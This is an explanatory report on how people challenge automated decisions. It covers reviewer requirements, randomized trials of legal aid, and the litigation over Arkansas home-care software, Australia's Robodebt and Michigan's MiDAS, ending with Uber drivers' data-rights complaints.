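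### What a reviewer needs

| The reviewer needs | For Irena's refusal | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Permission to approve the loan despite the score | The reviewer can only pass on the software's answer |
| Time | Long enough to read the file and contact the phone company | The reviewer glances at the score and confirms it |
| Evidence | The credit file, the bank's reasons and Irena's documents | The reviewer sees the same wrong debt that the software saw |
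| A record of reasons | A note of what the reviewer checked and why the decision stands or changes | Nobody can tell a real review from a click |

The record matters most if Irena takes the case further. The main dispute can then be over how much a human did, as it was between Uber and its drivers. External reviewers need the evidence just as much, because a dispute body can't judge a deleted post if the platform won't hand it over.

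The reviewer should probably also assess the application before seeing the score. The dermatology experiment suggests this, as does a study of AI code reviewers that *Counting the Bandages* cites. In that study, warning the reviewers about misleading information did not restore their ability to find faults, but removing the information did. People may respond differently from AI reviewers, so a bank should test this on its own staff.

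A bank that refuses 10,000 people may be unable to review every case carefully. But if only 100 of them challenge the decision, spending a full hour on each case takes 100 hours. Because so few people challenge their refusals, the bank can review each challenge properly, but this doesn't help the other 9,900 people.

Reviewers who never change a decision may be checking excellent software or approving everything without looking. A bank could find out which by adding refusals it knows to be wrong to the reviewers' queue and counting how many they catch. However, *Counting the Bandages* warns that planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones. The paper also gives a rule for deciding when human checks are unnecessary. To show that fewer than 1% of decisions are wrong, an organisation needs about 300 audited cases in a row without an error. If the true error rate were 1%, a run like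 that would happen about one time in 20.

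## Does help from an adviser or representative change the outcome?

People with an adviser or lawyer usually win more often than people without one. In 1986, British social security tribunals found for the claimant in 47.8% of appeals where a representative attended and 18.9% of the rest, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1987), the record of the UK Parliament. The figures don't show whether computers had any part in the original decisions.

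The gap of 29 points is misleading, because in 57,017 of the 98,556 appeals without a representative, the claimant didn't attend either. Claimants who came alone won 32% of the time, and the figures imply that those who stayed away won about 9%. People with a representative had a success rate 16 points higher than those who came alone. The true effect of representation could be larger, since a representative may persuade someone to attend who otherwise wouldn't, or smaller, because advisers may pick the strong cases.

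Suppose 100 refused borrowers ask a debt charity for help. Fifty have strong cases and a 60% chance of winning alone, and 50 have weak cases and a 20% chance. The charity has time for 50 people, so it takes 40 strong cases and ten weak ones. Even if its help makes no difference, its clients win 26 of their 50 cases (52%) while the people it turned away win 14 of theirs (28%), so the charity seems to have raised its clients' chance of winning by 24 percentage points.

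Selection can also make lawyers look harmful. *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) cites seven studies of American juvenile courts in which children with lawyers were placed in custody or away from home more often than children without them. Adjusting for the offence and the child's record didn't remove the difference. Judges had probably appointed lawyers mainly for the children they already expected to lock up. Researchers can adjust only for what the files record, and files rarely show how persistent or articulate someone is, though those qualities probably help people both to find a lawyer and to win.

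### Studies of existing cases

People with representation have continued to win British benefit appeals more often than those without. In 2012/13, 63% of appellants with representation won, compared with 47% of all appellants, according to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, a report by the British law reform charity JUSTICE. The 47% includes people with representation, so the success rate for those without it must have been lower. These figures are not adjusted for differences between the people who get help and those who don't.

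Hazel Genn and Yvette Genn tried to separate the effect of representation from other influences on the result in *The Effectiveness of Representation at Tribunals* (1989), a report for the Lord Chancellor's Department, the ministry then responsible for the courts. They used statistical analysis, and also interviewed people and observed hearings. In a review, *Representation at Tribunals*, a law lecturer at the University of Glasgow called their conclusion that representation has an independent effect "virtually unassailable". That is too strong, because representatives weren't assigned at random. Still, observing hearings can show how a representative helps, which win rates can't.

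Genn and Genn also concluded that representation makes tribunal decisions more accurate. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Mackay, replied that his department had found no significant evidence that tribunals were inaccurate (Hansard, 1993). An extra win is a more accurate decision only if the claimant was entitled to win, and establishing that requires re-examining the case. Neither Genn and Genn nor any of the trials described below did this.

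In *Elements of Professional Expertise* (2015), the sociologist Rebecca Sandefur pooled earlier research on lawyers in civil cases. She used nonparametric bounding, which estimates the range of possible results without assuming that people with and without lawyers are alike. The Illinois News Bureau, the news office of Sandefur's university at the time, reports that the research covered 17 studies and about 18,000 cases over more than four decades.

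The British figures for 1986 are a simple example of bounding. Representatives attended 21.7% of appeals and won 47.8% of those, or 10.4 wins per 100 appeals overall. If every claimant had had a representative, the success rate could have been anywhere from 10.4%, if all the other claimants had still lost, to 88.7%, if they had all won. By the same reasoning, the success rate with no representatives could have been anywhere from 14.8% to 36.5%. The effect of representation therefore lies between a loss of 26 percentage points and a gain of 74, and narrowing that range requires further assumptions or better data.

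Sandefur concluded only that the effect of lawyers is "potentially very large". Greiner and Pattanayak, who had read an earlier draft, objected that nothing showed where the true effect lay within such wide bounds. They added that the pooled studies covered only cases that reached a hearing, although a lawyer might settle a case or persuade the client to drop it before then.

Sandefur told the news bureau that in courts that handle cases in a hurry, a lawyer's arrival makes everyone stop and consider that "maybe this case is different". If she is right, part of the benefit of having a lawyer comes from getting someone to pay attention, which an experienced adviser without a law degree might also manage.

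### Offering help at random

A trial avoids the selection problem by offering help at random. Legal aid offices usually have more applicants than they can take, so some have agreed to choose among them by lottery. If the trial is large enough, the people who were offered help and those who weren't should be similar in persistence, luck and the strength of their cases.

Greiner and Pattanayak ran a trial with 207 people who phoned the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a law office run by supervised Harvard students, between 2008 and 2010. All were in disputes over unemployment benefits in Massachusetts. In each case, a state employee had contacted the worker and the employer, collected documents and decided on the claim, so the decisions weren't automated. The losing side could then have a completely new hearing before an examiner. The researchers randomly chose 78 people to be offered a student representative.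 The bureau gave the other 129 people the phone numbers of other organisations.

Of those with an offer of help, 76% won, compared with 72% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 16. With some adjustment for people's backgrounds, the upper limit falls to 9. A gain of 15 points or more is unlikely, but the trial doesn't prove that the offer was useless.

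The offer of help delayed the decision. People with an offer waited an average of 53 days after their first interview with the bureau, compared with 37 for the others, because students needed time to investigate and prepare. The state had wrongly refused benefits to about a third of the bureau's clients, so accepting free help probably made many of these people wait longer for their money.

An earlier study of the same hearings, without random assignment, estimated the gain from representation at 19 to 24 points. It counted only claimants who attended, and it measured representation from any source rather than an offer from one office. But selection alone could produce a gap that size, as it did in the example of the imaginary debt charity.

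Greiner and Pattanayak suspect that the people who phoned the bureau didn't need much help. Among callers appealing against a refusal, those without an offer won 65% of the time, compared with 47% for all such appeals across the state. Any service that waits for people to call may attract those who need less help, because callers have already recognised a problem, found the number and kept trying. The hearings were also fairly easy to manage alone, because the employee who made the first decision had already collected the documents, the examiner asked most of the questions, and the issues were often simple.

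### An offer of help and help itself

The trial measured the effect of being offered a representative, not the effect of having one. Some people never take up an offer, and others find help elsewhere. This also happened in earlier American trials, including two in juvenile courts that the researchers called Zenith and Gotham. The table uses figures from Greiner and Pattanayak to show the shares of people who had a representative.

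| Trial | Had a representative after an offer | Had one without an offer | Effect of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenith juvenile court | 82% | 39% | Delinquency findings fell from 56% to 40% |
| Gotham juvenile court | 83% | 11% | None visible |
| Manhattan housing court | 56% | 4% | Fewer judgments against tenants |
| Massachusetts unemployment appeals | Over 90% | About 39% | No clear gain; about two weeks' delay |

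In Massachusetts, the offer raised the share of people with a representative by about 51 percentage points, from 39% to 90%. If having a representative raised everyone's chance of winning by 20 points, the offer would raise the overall win rate by only about 10 points (0.51 × 20). Dividing the observed gain of almost 5 points by 0.51 would mean that representation itself added about 9 points, but it also nearly doubles the uncertainty.

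Comparing the people who had representatives with those who didn't would bring the selection problem back, because someone who finds another lawyer after the bureau turns them down is probably unusually determined. Greiner and Pattanayak tried to separate these "Go-Getters" from everyone else, but their estimates of the effect of representation ranged from a 14-point drop in the chance of winning to a 23-point rise, an interval they call useless.

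The effect of offering help is often what an organisation most needs to know. A bank can print an adviser's phone number on Irena's refusal, but it can't make her call. If only three in 100 people call, printing the number has done little for the other 97, however good the adviser is.

### How much help do people need?

Two further trials compared full representation with limited help for people facing eviction in Massachusetts. Landlords and other owners brought the cases, which did not concern automated decisions.

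*How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) reports the trial in which most of the cases that went to court were in a specialist Housing Court. All 184 households first got either a class on eviction cases, which included help with court forms, or a meeting with a lawyer. Then 85 of them, chosen at random, were offered a lawyer for the whole case. The other 99 could have a "lawyer for the day", who would negotiate for them in the corridor and at mediation but wouldn't file motions or speak in court. On average, the households offered a lawyer for the whole case got 12.4 hours of a lawyer's time, and the others got an estimated 1.7.

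The extra ten hours made no statistically significant difference to whether tenants kept their homes, how much they paid or how much work the court had to do. The trial was small and could detect only large differences. It also had no group of tenants who got no help, so it can't show that lawyers are useless to tenants. A brief negotiation by a lawyer might have helped a great deal, leaving little for the longer service to add.

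The same researchers got a very different result in the companion trial, in a Massachusetts District Court. About two-thirds of the people offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one-third of those with only limited help.

The juvenile trials suggest that results can differ so much between courts partly because some courts limit what lawyers can do. In Gotham, judges ran informal hearings and discouraged lawyers from insisting on their clients' rights, such as the right to question witnesses. Lawyers there made no visible difference, while those in Zenith did. Greiner and colleagues raise this as a possible explanation for their Housing Court result. Nearly all of those cases ended in an agreement, and only seven of the 137 that went to court had a hearing with evidence, so a lawyer's skill at presenting evidence could rarely matter.

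Help with paperwork may not be enough either. In a study of one California court, help drafting a reply to an eviction lawsuit had no measurable effect on how the case ended, according to a summary by LegalAidResearch. The study didn't assign the help at random, so it is weaker evidence than the Massachusetts trials, but the result is plausible because a tenant with a well-drafted reply still has to negotiate with the landlord's lawyer.

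### Not knowing and not managing

The people in the unemployment and Housing Court trials had all contacted a legal aid office themselves, which many people with legal problems never do. According to *Randomized Evaluation*, a set of slides by Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, about 20% of people with legal problems seek legal help and get it, another 20% seek it without success, and the rest "lump it".

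A much larger trial did reach people who hadn't asked for help. *Take-up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) studied 30,000 older Americans who probably qualified for SNAP, the federal food benefit, but weren't receiving it. One group got a notice that they were probably eligible, another got the same information and an offer of help with applying, and a control group got neither. The trial was about claiming a benefit, not appealing against a refusal, whether by software or a person.

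| Group | Enrolled within nine months |
|---|---|
| Control | 6% |
| Information | 11% |
| Information and help with applying | 18% |

Information alone raised enrolment by 5 percentage points, and the offer of help raised it by another 7. Some people hadn't applied because they didn't know they qualified, while others knew but didn't manage to apply alone. Better notices would help only the first group. Even with both information and an offer of help, 82% didn't enrol, though some of them may have been ineligible or content without the benefit.

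What Works Growth's *Toolkit Evidence on Interventions to Increase Take Up* puts the cost per enrollee at $20 for information alone and $60 for information with help. If those are costs per additional enrolment, information alone costs $1,000 for every 1,000 people and enrols 50 of them. Adding help raises the cost to $7,200 and the number enrolled to 120, so each of the further 70 enrolments costs about $89. That is much less than the cost of 12 hours of a lawyer's time, and may be good value for a benefit that continues for months.

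However, the people who applied or enrolled because of either approach were less sick than enrollees in the control group and received lower benefits. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo interpret this as a sign that needier people face greater obstacles. If the same is true of challenges, putting an adviser's phone number on every refusal could raise the use rate and still miss those with the most to lose.

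### Does the helper need to be a lawyer?

Benefit appeals depend largely on evidence. JUSTICE describes a report that rated what improves an appellant's chances. Supporting evidence from a health or social care professional scored highest. Having an adviser present scored 67%, while having a lawyer scored only 17%. These ratings are opinions, so they don't measure how many extra appeals each kind of helper wins. But they make sense, because a welfare adviser who knows the rules can tell a doctor what a supporting letter needs to cover, and that may matter more than arguing the case at the hearing.

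Earlier research on American unemployment appeals also suggested that union representatives, paralegals and law students could be effective. Greiner and Pattanayak distrust that research because it compared people who had found help with people who hadn't. Their own trial tested help from law students, but not whether lawyers would have done better. There seems to be no comparable trial of patient advocates, who help people challenge insurers' refusals. The high success rate of Medicare Advantage appeals is no substitute for a trial, because it doesn't show what would have happened without a doctor's help.

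### Would the same help work against software?

No trial seems to have randomly offered help to people refused by software, so applying these findings to automated decisions is a guess. The guess is safest for the earliest steps, because someone who doesn't know she can ask for a review, or can't face the form, has much the same problem whether an official or a computer refused her. The food benefit trial suggests that a clear notice would help some of these people and that practical help would reach more. The gains may well be smaller for challenges, because a person who has just been refused has more reason to expect another refusal.

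In the FTC's study of credit files, people with a researcher's help disputed items far more often than consumers normally do. This is the closest evidence involving data that software uses. The study had no group without help, so it can't show how much of the difference the help caused, but it suggests that advisers could do a lot of good just by going through the file with people.

The results from hearings are harder to apply to a case like Irena's. In Massachusetts, an examiner asked the questions and an employee had already collected the documents. If Irena asks her bank for a review, she may not get a hearing, and perhaps nobody will look for evidence for her. An adviser who finds the stranger's debt and sends proof to both the bank and the credit agency could therefore make more difference than the Harvard students did. But if her complaint is about the scoring model and neither company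 will disclose how it works, even a good lawyer will have little to argue with, much like the lawyers in Gotham.

Small losses also limit how much help makes sense. Irena expects to lose 200 euros by borrowing elsewhere, which wouldn't pay for 12 hours of a lawyer's time and might not pay for two. Someone in her position can realistically choose only between a short session with an adviser and no help, and the eviction trials didn't compare those. A lawyer might still take her case to change how the agency treats everyone, but trials of individual cases can't measure that benefit.

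A large lender could run the missing trial. It would send some refused applicants its usual letter and others a letter offering an adviser's help, then count how many refusals in each group it later changed. The count has to include everyone who got a letter, whether or not they called the adviser. Suppose challenges normally change 0.4% of refusals and the offer doubles that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the lender would need about 5,800 people in each group. A lender that refuses 10,000 people a year could finish in about 14 months, but a debt charity with a few hundred clients couldn't do it alone.

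## How have legal aid lawyers challenged automated government systems?

Legal aid offices, which give free legal help to people who can't afford it, have influenced automated decisions most through lawsuits that also help people who never call a lawyer. The best-known of these lawsuits were about home care in Arkansas and welfare debts in Australia.

### Home care in Arkansas

Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for carers who help some disabled and elderly people in Arkansas wash, eat and get out of bed. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person at home and used professional judgement to decide how many hours of care they needed. KHOZ's *Lawsuit for in home care in Arkansas including Yellville woman continues* explains that the state then switched to software called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs. A nurse still asked the questions, but the software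 used the answers to sort people into groups, which determined their hours.

About 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme faced cuts, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by a lawyer who fought the cuts while at Legal Aid of Arkansas. People with conditions such as quadriplegia and multiple sclerosis lost between 20% and 50% of their hours of care. Some lay in their own waste, or got bedsores because nobody came to turn them.

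The lawyers noticed the problem because people with lifelong conditions began calling about it at around the same time. Kevin De Liban, who led the litigation, represented more than 1,800 people in his 13 years at the office, according to PBS's *Arkansas Lawyer on Medicaid Work Requirements* (2025). A disabled woman who loses a third of her care might think the nurse misjudged her, but a lawyer who hears from several such people, none of whom has got any better, has good reason to suspect the method used to allocate care.

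In May 2016 Legal Aid of Arkansas sued in federal court for two clients, Bradley Ledgerwood, 34, and Ethel Jacobs, 90. Its *Legal Aid Files Lawsuit Against DHS* (2016) says the clients accused the state's Department of Human Services of violating the constitutional right to due process, Medicaid law and disability discrimination law. The judge agreed that the state's letters did not properly explain the cuts. But better letters didn't restore anyone's hours, so the lawyers also sued in state court.

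Suing let the lawyers demand documents and question witnesses under oath, which revealed two errors that no client could have found from her own letter. The software supplier had installed a version that did not account for problems related to diabetes. The software also handled cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few.

In May 2018, a little over two years after the first cuts, a state judge banned the use of RUGs for everyone on the programme, including people who had never complained. The judge did so because the state had adopted the system without giving the public proper notice and a chance to comment. The coding errors probably made the case more persuasive, but they weren't the legal ground for the ruling, so the state could introduce another system as long as it followed the procedure.

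It did so in 2019. The replacement "has its own set up problems", according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *AR Choices Program Case*. Jacquelyn Dearmore, a 71-year-old with leukaemia, had her help cut from 33 hours a week to 24 after a state contractor assessed her under the new system. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *2nd suit filed over in-home care cuts* reports that she had appealed two weeks before the cut and ticked a box asking to keep her hours in the meantime, but the state cut them anyway. According to her lawsuit, she had to skip about one meal a day. A right to appeal does little to protect someone in her position if the decision takes effect before anyone hears the appeal.

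The state settled with Dearmore and two other legal aid clients in 2023, about four years after the new system began. It paid $460,000, including legal costs, and agreed to improve the programme for all its roughly 11,000 members, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three Disabled Arkansans Obtain Historic Settlement and Program Improvements* (2023).

### How Robodebt calculated a debt

From 2015, the Australian government ran a scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. Software compared the income people had reported to Centrelink, the benefits agency, with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two didn't match, the person had to explain why, often by finding payslips several years old. If they didn't explain, the system could spread the annual income evenly over the year and bill them for the apparent overpayment.

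Suppose Mia has no work for 13 fortnights and claims benefits. She then finds a job and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the next 13, a total of $26,000. She reports all of this correctly. Averaging gives her an income of 26,000 / 26 = $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she was unemployed. For simplicity, assume she loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight. The system calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by 0.5 × 900 = $450 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, and sends her a bill for $5,850, although she owes nothing.

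Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount all year, but most people on benefits had irregular incomes, and the law based their entitlement on what they earned each fortnight. Officials had good reason to know this. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on the scheme in 2023. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, tested averaging in 2014 and found that just over 95% of the debts it produced differed from those staff calculated by hand. That year, a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that debts calculated this way might not comply with that law.

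At first, staff did not check mismatches before the letters went out. The online system then worked so badly that the government had to hire many temporary staff, which gave people a larger part in later debts. From mid-2017 to mid-2020, officials used averaging in 52% to 66% of debts. At the scheme's peak, the government sent 20,000 debt notices a week, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Beyond Robodebt*.

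### Winning at the tribunal

In 2016 and 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal overturned some debts based on averaged tax data after people appealed. On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, went further and held that such data could not prove a debt. He ordered Human Services to recalculate the debt from the person's pay records, which it had the legal power to obtain. One of the department's lawyers found no error in the ruling and no grounds for an appeal.

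Human Services obeyed the ruling in that one case but kept averaging everyone else's income. It could do this quietly because the tribunal did not publish decisions from its first tier, where Carney sat. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, a government appeal to the second tier would have made the case public. Officials also didn't tell other tribunal members about the ruling, so those members kept hearing similar cases without knowing that the government had accepted it. In 2018 Social Services dropped an appeal against another of these decisions, after a warning in an internal note that the appeal would make the question of legality public.

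A government might prefer to concede individual cases because a public ruling could cost it far more. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) records that the government unlawfully demanded at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or about $4,070 each. Conceding 1,000 cases would therefore have cost about $4 million, while a single public ruling against income averaging put the whole $1.763 billion at risk. A department that cared only about money would concede every case it was likely to lose. The overturn rate could then reach 100% without changing any decision that people hadn't challenged.

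### The test cases

As many people asked Victoria Legal Aid for help with social security in the first seven days of January 2017 as in all of January 2016, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Legal Aid's robodebt concerns shut out by government*. The surge doesn't prove that the decisions were wrong, because news coverage also makes people call. But the lawyers could compare the debt letters with the law, and they quickly decided that the scheme was unlawful and that they should look for a test case. Unlike their colleagues in Arkansas, they didn't need to see the code, because the flaw was clear to anyone who understood the averaging.

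It still took two years to get a case to court. Madeleine Masterton received her letter in mid-2018 and eventually phoned Victoria Legal Aid, which filed her case in the Federal Court on 4 February 2019. Five days later, Human Services recalculated her debt, which could have left the court with nothing to decide. The government had done the same "on 76 other occasions", according to Alison Byrnes MP's *Question without notice*. If the government recalculates the debt whenever a case becomes a serious threat, lawyers can keep winning for individual clients without ever getting a ruling.

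In March 2019 the government's lawyers advised it that Masterton had good prospects of winning. The Royal Commission found that Human Services then tried to avoid a ruling on averaging without revealing its legal position. In June, Victoria Legal Aid filed a second case, for Deanna Amato, who had been billed $2,754, including a penalty fee (Victoria Legal Aid, *Explainer*, 2019). After she sued, Centrelink recalculated the overpayment at $1.48. "I'm stunned that it was recalculated so easily," she told The New Daily (*Centrelink clears robo-debt in legal case*, 2019).

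Meanwhile, the lawyers who advised the government on Masterton's case had recommended getting an opinion from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, before deciding what to do about the scheme as a whole. Human Services took five months to ask for it. The opinion arrived on 24 September 2019, but the minister did not learn of it until 29 October. By then, another lawyer had advised that there was no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim.

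On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaging alone. SBS's *Government defeated in landmark robo-debt test case* reports that the Amato case ended eight days later, when the government conceded that Amato's debt was unlawful. Carney had reached the same conclusion about averaging more than two and a half years earlier.

The sequence of legal advice is strong evidence that Victoria Legal Aid's test cases mattered, because the opinion that led the government to stop averaging income began with a recommendation in Masterton's case, before any court had ruled. But campaigners, journalists and a private class action also put pressure on the government, so National Legal Aid's *Robodebt report highlights the connection between the public good and legal assistance* (2023) is too generous in crediting the litigation with the whole $1.76 billion in refunds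 and cancelled debts. Victoria Legal Aid's *Learning from the failures of Robodebt* more modestly says that its work contributed to a broader campaign.

### Getting the money back

The private law firm Gordon Legal started a class action on the day the government announced the end of averaging. Because the lawsuit was on behalf of everyone affected, the government could no longer end the dispute by recalculating one person's debt. It agreed to repay the roughly $751 million it had collected from 381,000 people and to pay another $112 million in compensation. Almost a third of the people in the class action got nothing from the settlement, according to *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient* (Williams, McEwan and Carter, 2021).

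The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence about what ministers and officials had known. The claimants' lawyers reopened the case and added a claim of misfeasance in public office, a deliberate or reckless abuse of official power. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) approved a new settlement to replace the first. About 125,000 registered claimants will share $475 million, as SBS News (2026) reports in *Robodebt victims share in millions*. The payments average $3,800 each and come some 11 years after the scheme began. The company that funded the class action has since appealed over its own share (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

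### Why the Ombudsman didn't stop it

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the Australian government, began looking into Robodebt in January 2017, more than two years before Masterton sued. An investigation of the whole scheme might have made a test case unnecessary. The Ombudsman's staff rightly asked Social Services what legal basis it had for averaging.

Social Services at first withheld its 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman. When his staff asked again, it sent that advice along with new advice that supported averaging, and falsely claimed that Human Services had changed the scheme to deal with the earlier concerns. The head of Social Services also wrote that the scheme complied with the law, without checking whether it did. The Ombudsman relied heavily on this assurance, and his April 2017 report did not examine whether averaging was lawful. Both departments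 then cited the report to defend the scheme.

Officials misled the Ombudsman, but the Royal Commission also blamed his office. The office had powers to compel answers and didn't use them, although the information it received was plainly incomplete. It could also have got its own legal advice. In early 2019 the Ombudsman drafted a follow-up report with a section on legality. The head of Human Services objected that the section might influence the Masterton case and said the legal position was "not uncertain". The Ombudsman removed the section on 13 March, two weeks before the government's lawyers advised that Masterton was likely to win.

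The Royal Commission concluded that litigation was needed to expose the scheme. Masterton's lawyers had to pursue their client's interests whether or not the government cooperated, whereas the Ombudsman's office normally worked by cooperating with the government. The office chose that approach, and other ombudsmen have been readier to criticise a government publicly, as the Dutch ombudsman was in the childcare benefits scandal.

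The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) later investigated officials' conduct. It found that a former deputy secretary of Social Services had acted corruptly by misleading the Ombudsman, according to AAP's *Grossly disappointing*, but it did not refer the matter to prosecutors because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial. The Royal Commission recommended that department heads have a legal duty to help with the Ombudsman's investigations, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-tier decisions on benefits.

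### Fraud accusations in Michigan

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system, MiDAS, to accuse people of fraud without human checks and automatically add large fines. The state later acknowledged the lack of checks, according to Bridge Michigan. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that the agency first estimated that this had affected more than 40,000 people.

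The agency then reviewed the old cases, whether or not people had appealed. By 2017 it had found that 85% of about 40,000 fraud findings made by the software alone were wrong, as were 44% of about 22,600 findings in which staff had taken some part. Staff involvement may not explain the lower error rate, since the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and 44% is still very high for accusations of fraud.

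Private lawyers filed a class action in 2015, and a judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024. According to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024), the settlement covered about 3,000 people. State Supreme Court rulings had limited whom the lawyers could represent, so this was less than a tenth of the number the agency first estimated were affected. The agency refunded other people after its own review, but they got no share of the settlement. In *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), the Michigan Department of Attorney General promised payment by the end of March 2024, more than ten years after the first accusations.

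| Case | People affected | First harm to end of the practice | First harm to compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas home care | About 4,000 | Just over 2 years | None under the 2018 ruling |
| Robodebt | About 433,000 | About 4 years | About 5 years for refunds, 11 for the larger settlement |
| MiDAS | More than 40,000 | About 2 years | More than 10 years for the class action |

There seems to be no reliable count of how many of these people appealed individually, so the share who did can't be calculated for any of the three cases.

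### What advisers can and can't notice

Legal aid lawyers spotted the faults in Arkansas and Australia because they affected so many people. If a benefits system wrongly refused 500 people a year and one in 100 of them called a legal aid office, there would be only five calls a year, probably to different lawyers, and nobody would see a pattern. If the same fault affected 50,000 people, there would be 500 calls. An office could improve its chances of spotting smaller faults by recording the type of decision and the reason given in every case, and by comparing its records with those of other offices.

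Experience from one case can make the next easier, because the lawyers know which documents to ask for. De Liban later founded TechTonic Justice, a non-profit that helps low-income people harmed by AI. It has joined Legal Aid of Nebraska and others in a similar lawsuit over an algorithm that cuts home care for people with developmental disabilities, as the National Health Law Program's *Bessey v. Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services* describes.

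### Who pays for a test case?

A test case is far too expensive for one person, but it would cost very little if everyone who benefited shared the bill. If the two Robodebt cases took $1 million of lawyers' time (an invented figure), that would be about $2.60 for each of the 381,000 people who got refunds, which averaged nearly $2,000. It would also be more than 350 times Amato's original bill. The people who benefit most have no practical way to share the cost beforehand, since most of them don't know they have been wronged. Someone else has to pay, and in Australia a legal aid office did, with no extra support when its workload surged.

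The Royal Commission recommended that the government take this kind of work into account when it next reviewed legal aid funding. The Australian Government's progress update, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, lists the recommendation as implemented because the review had to assess whether the existing funding agreement had met its objectives. That doesn't show that any office received more money for test cases. Governments also have a conflict of interest, because they fund lawsuits against themselves.

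### When a settlement comes too early

Because the government conceded Amato's case, no court heard a full argument about averaging and wrote a detailed judgment that later claimants could rely on. Amato was entitled to have her debt cleared, and a lawyer can't refuse a client's good offer just because a judgment would help other people. The lack of a judgment did little harm, because the government had already stopped averaging and the class action was under way. If the government had conceded Masterton's case as quickly and kept its legal advice secret, averaging could have continued.

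The first class action settlement had a different drawback. It brought people their money years earlier than a trial might have, but the lawyers agreed to it before seeing the evidence that later justified a much larger payment. Nobody would have found that evidence without the Royal Commission, which required a change of government, and lawyers planning an ordinary lawsuit cannot count on that.

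A win also covers only the fault that the lawyers challenged. The Amato case didn't deal with income apportionment, another method Australian officials had used to estimate how the pay on a payslip fell across different benefit periods. National Legal Aid later said that the government expected to waive or not raise 1.2 million debts based on this method in 2025–26. In Arkansas, the lawyers had to start again when the state replaced RUGs. A court order requiring outside testing of any new system might have saved some of that work, but judges who rule on procedure seldom go that far.

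### The cases nobody hears about

These three cases are famous because the lawyers won. Offices that looked for a test case and never found a client, or that settled quietly for one person, rarely publish an account. Lawyers' accounts of their victories also tend to make the process look more direct than it was. The cases are therefore good evidence that legal aid can end an unlawful automated system, but a very poor basis for estimating how often this happens.

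To estimate how often lawyers challenge faulty systems, and with what results, a researcher would have to start with the systems rather than the lawsuits. They could list every automated system that a sample of governments used to cut or refuse benefits over ten years, audit a random sample of decisions from each, and then check which of the faulty systems lawyers had challenged. The faults in the three famous cases were unusually easy to prove. Averaging was wrong for anyone with an irregular income, and MiDAS was wrong in most of its accusations. A system that wrongly refuses one applicant in 20 could harm as many people over time, but it would be much harder for a lawyer to notice and probably much harder for a judge to condemn.

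## How do unions and campaign groups use individual data rights together?

Legal aid lawyers usually discover a faulty system because people call them for help, but unions and campaign groups can go looking for one. Their members often work under the same software, so they can all ask the same company for their data and compare the answers. Drivers for the taxi app Uber have done this in France and Britain, with help from several organisations.

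### A complaint from 171 French drivers

Uber can instantly end a driver's income by deactivating their account. Brahim Ben Ali and 170 other French drivers complained about deactivations and about how Uber handled their data. The Swiss association PersonalData.IO had helped them obtain that data. According to its press release, *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), research initiated by the association revealed that the deactivations were automated.

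The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, took the complaint to the CNIL, France's data protection regulator. Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, so under the GDPR the Dutch regulator led the investigation. Most dates in the timeline come from the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), and the investigation's start date comes from *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*, a note by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

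| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2020 | The CNIL received the complaint (PersonalData.IO dates it to 2019) |
| April 2021 | The Dutch regulator began investigating |
| December 2023 | It fined Uber €10 million for not informing drivers properly |
| July 2024 | It fined Uber €290 million for sending drivers' data to the United States without proper safeguards |
| August 2026 | It fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for automated deactivations |

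The 2026 fine concerns fully automated decisions from 2018 to 2022. When Uber's software detected possible fraud, the driver's account was temporarily deactivated. Low customer ratings could also lead to a temporary deactivation, or a permanent one if they persisted. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the regulator found that Uber had broken the GDPR's ban on such decisions and had not told drivers enough about them, and Uber has since stopped making them.

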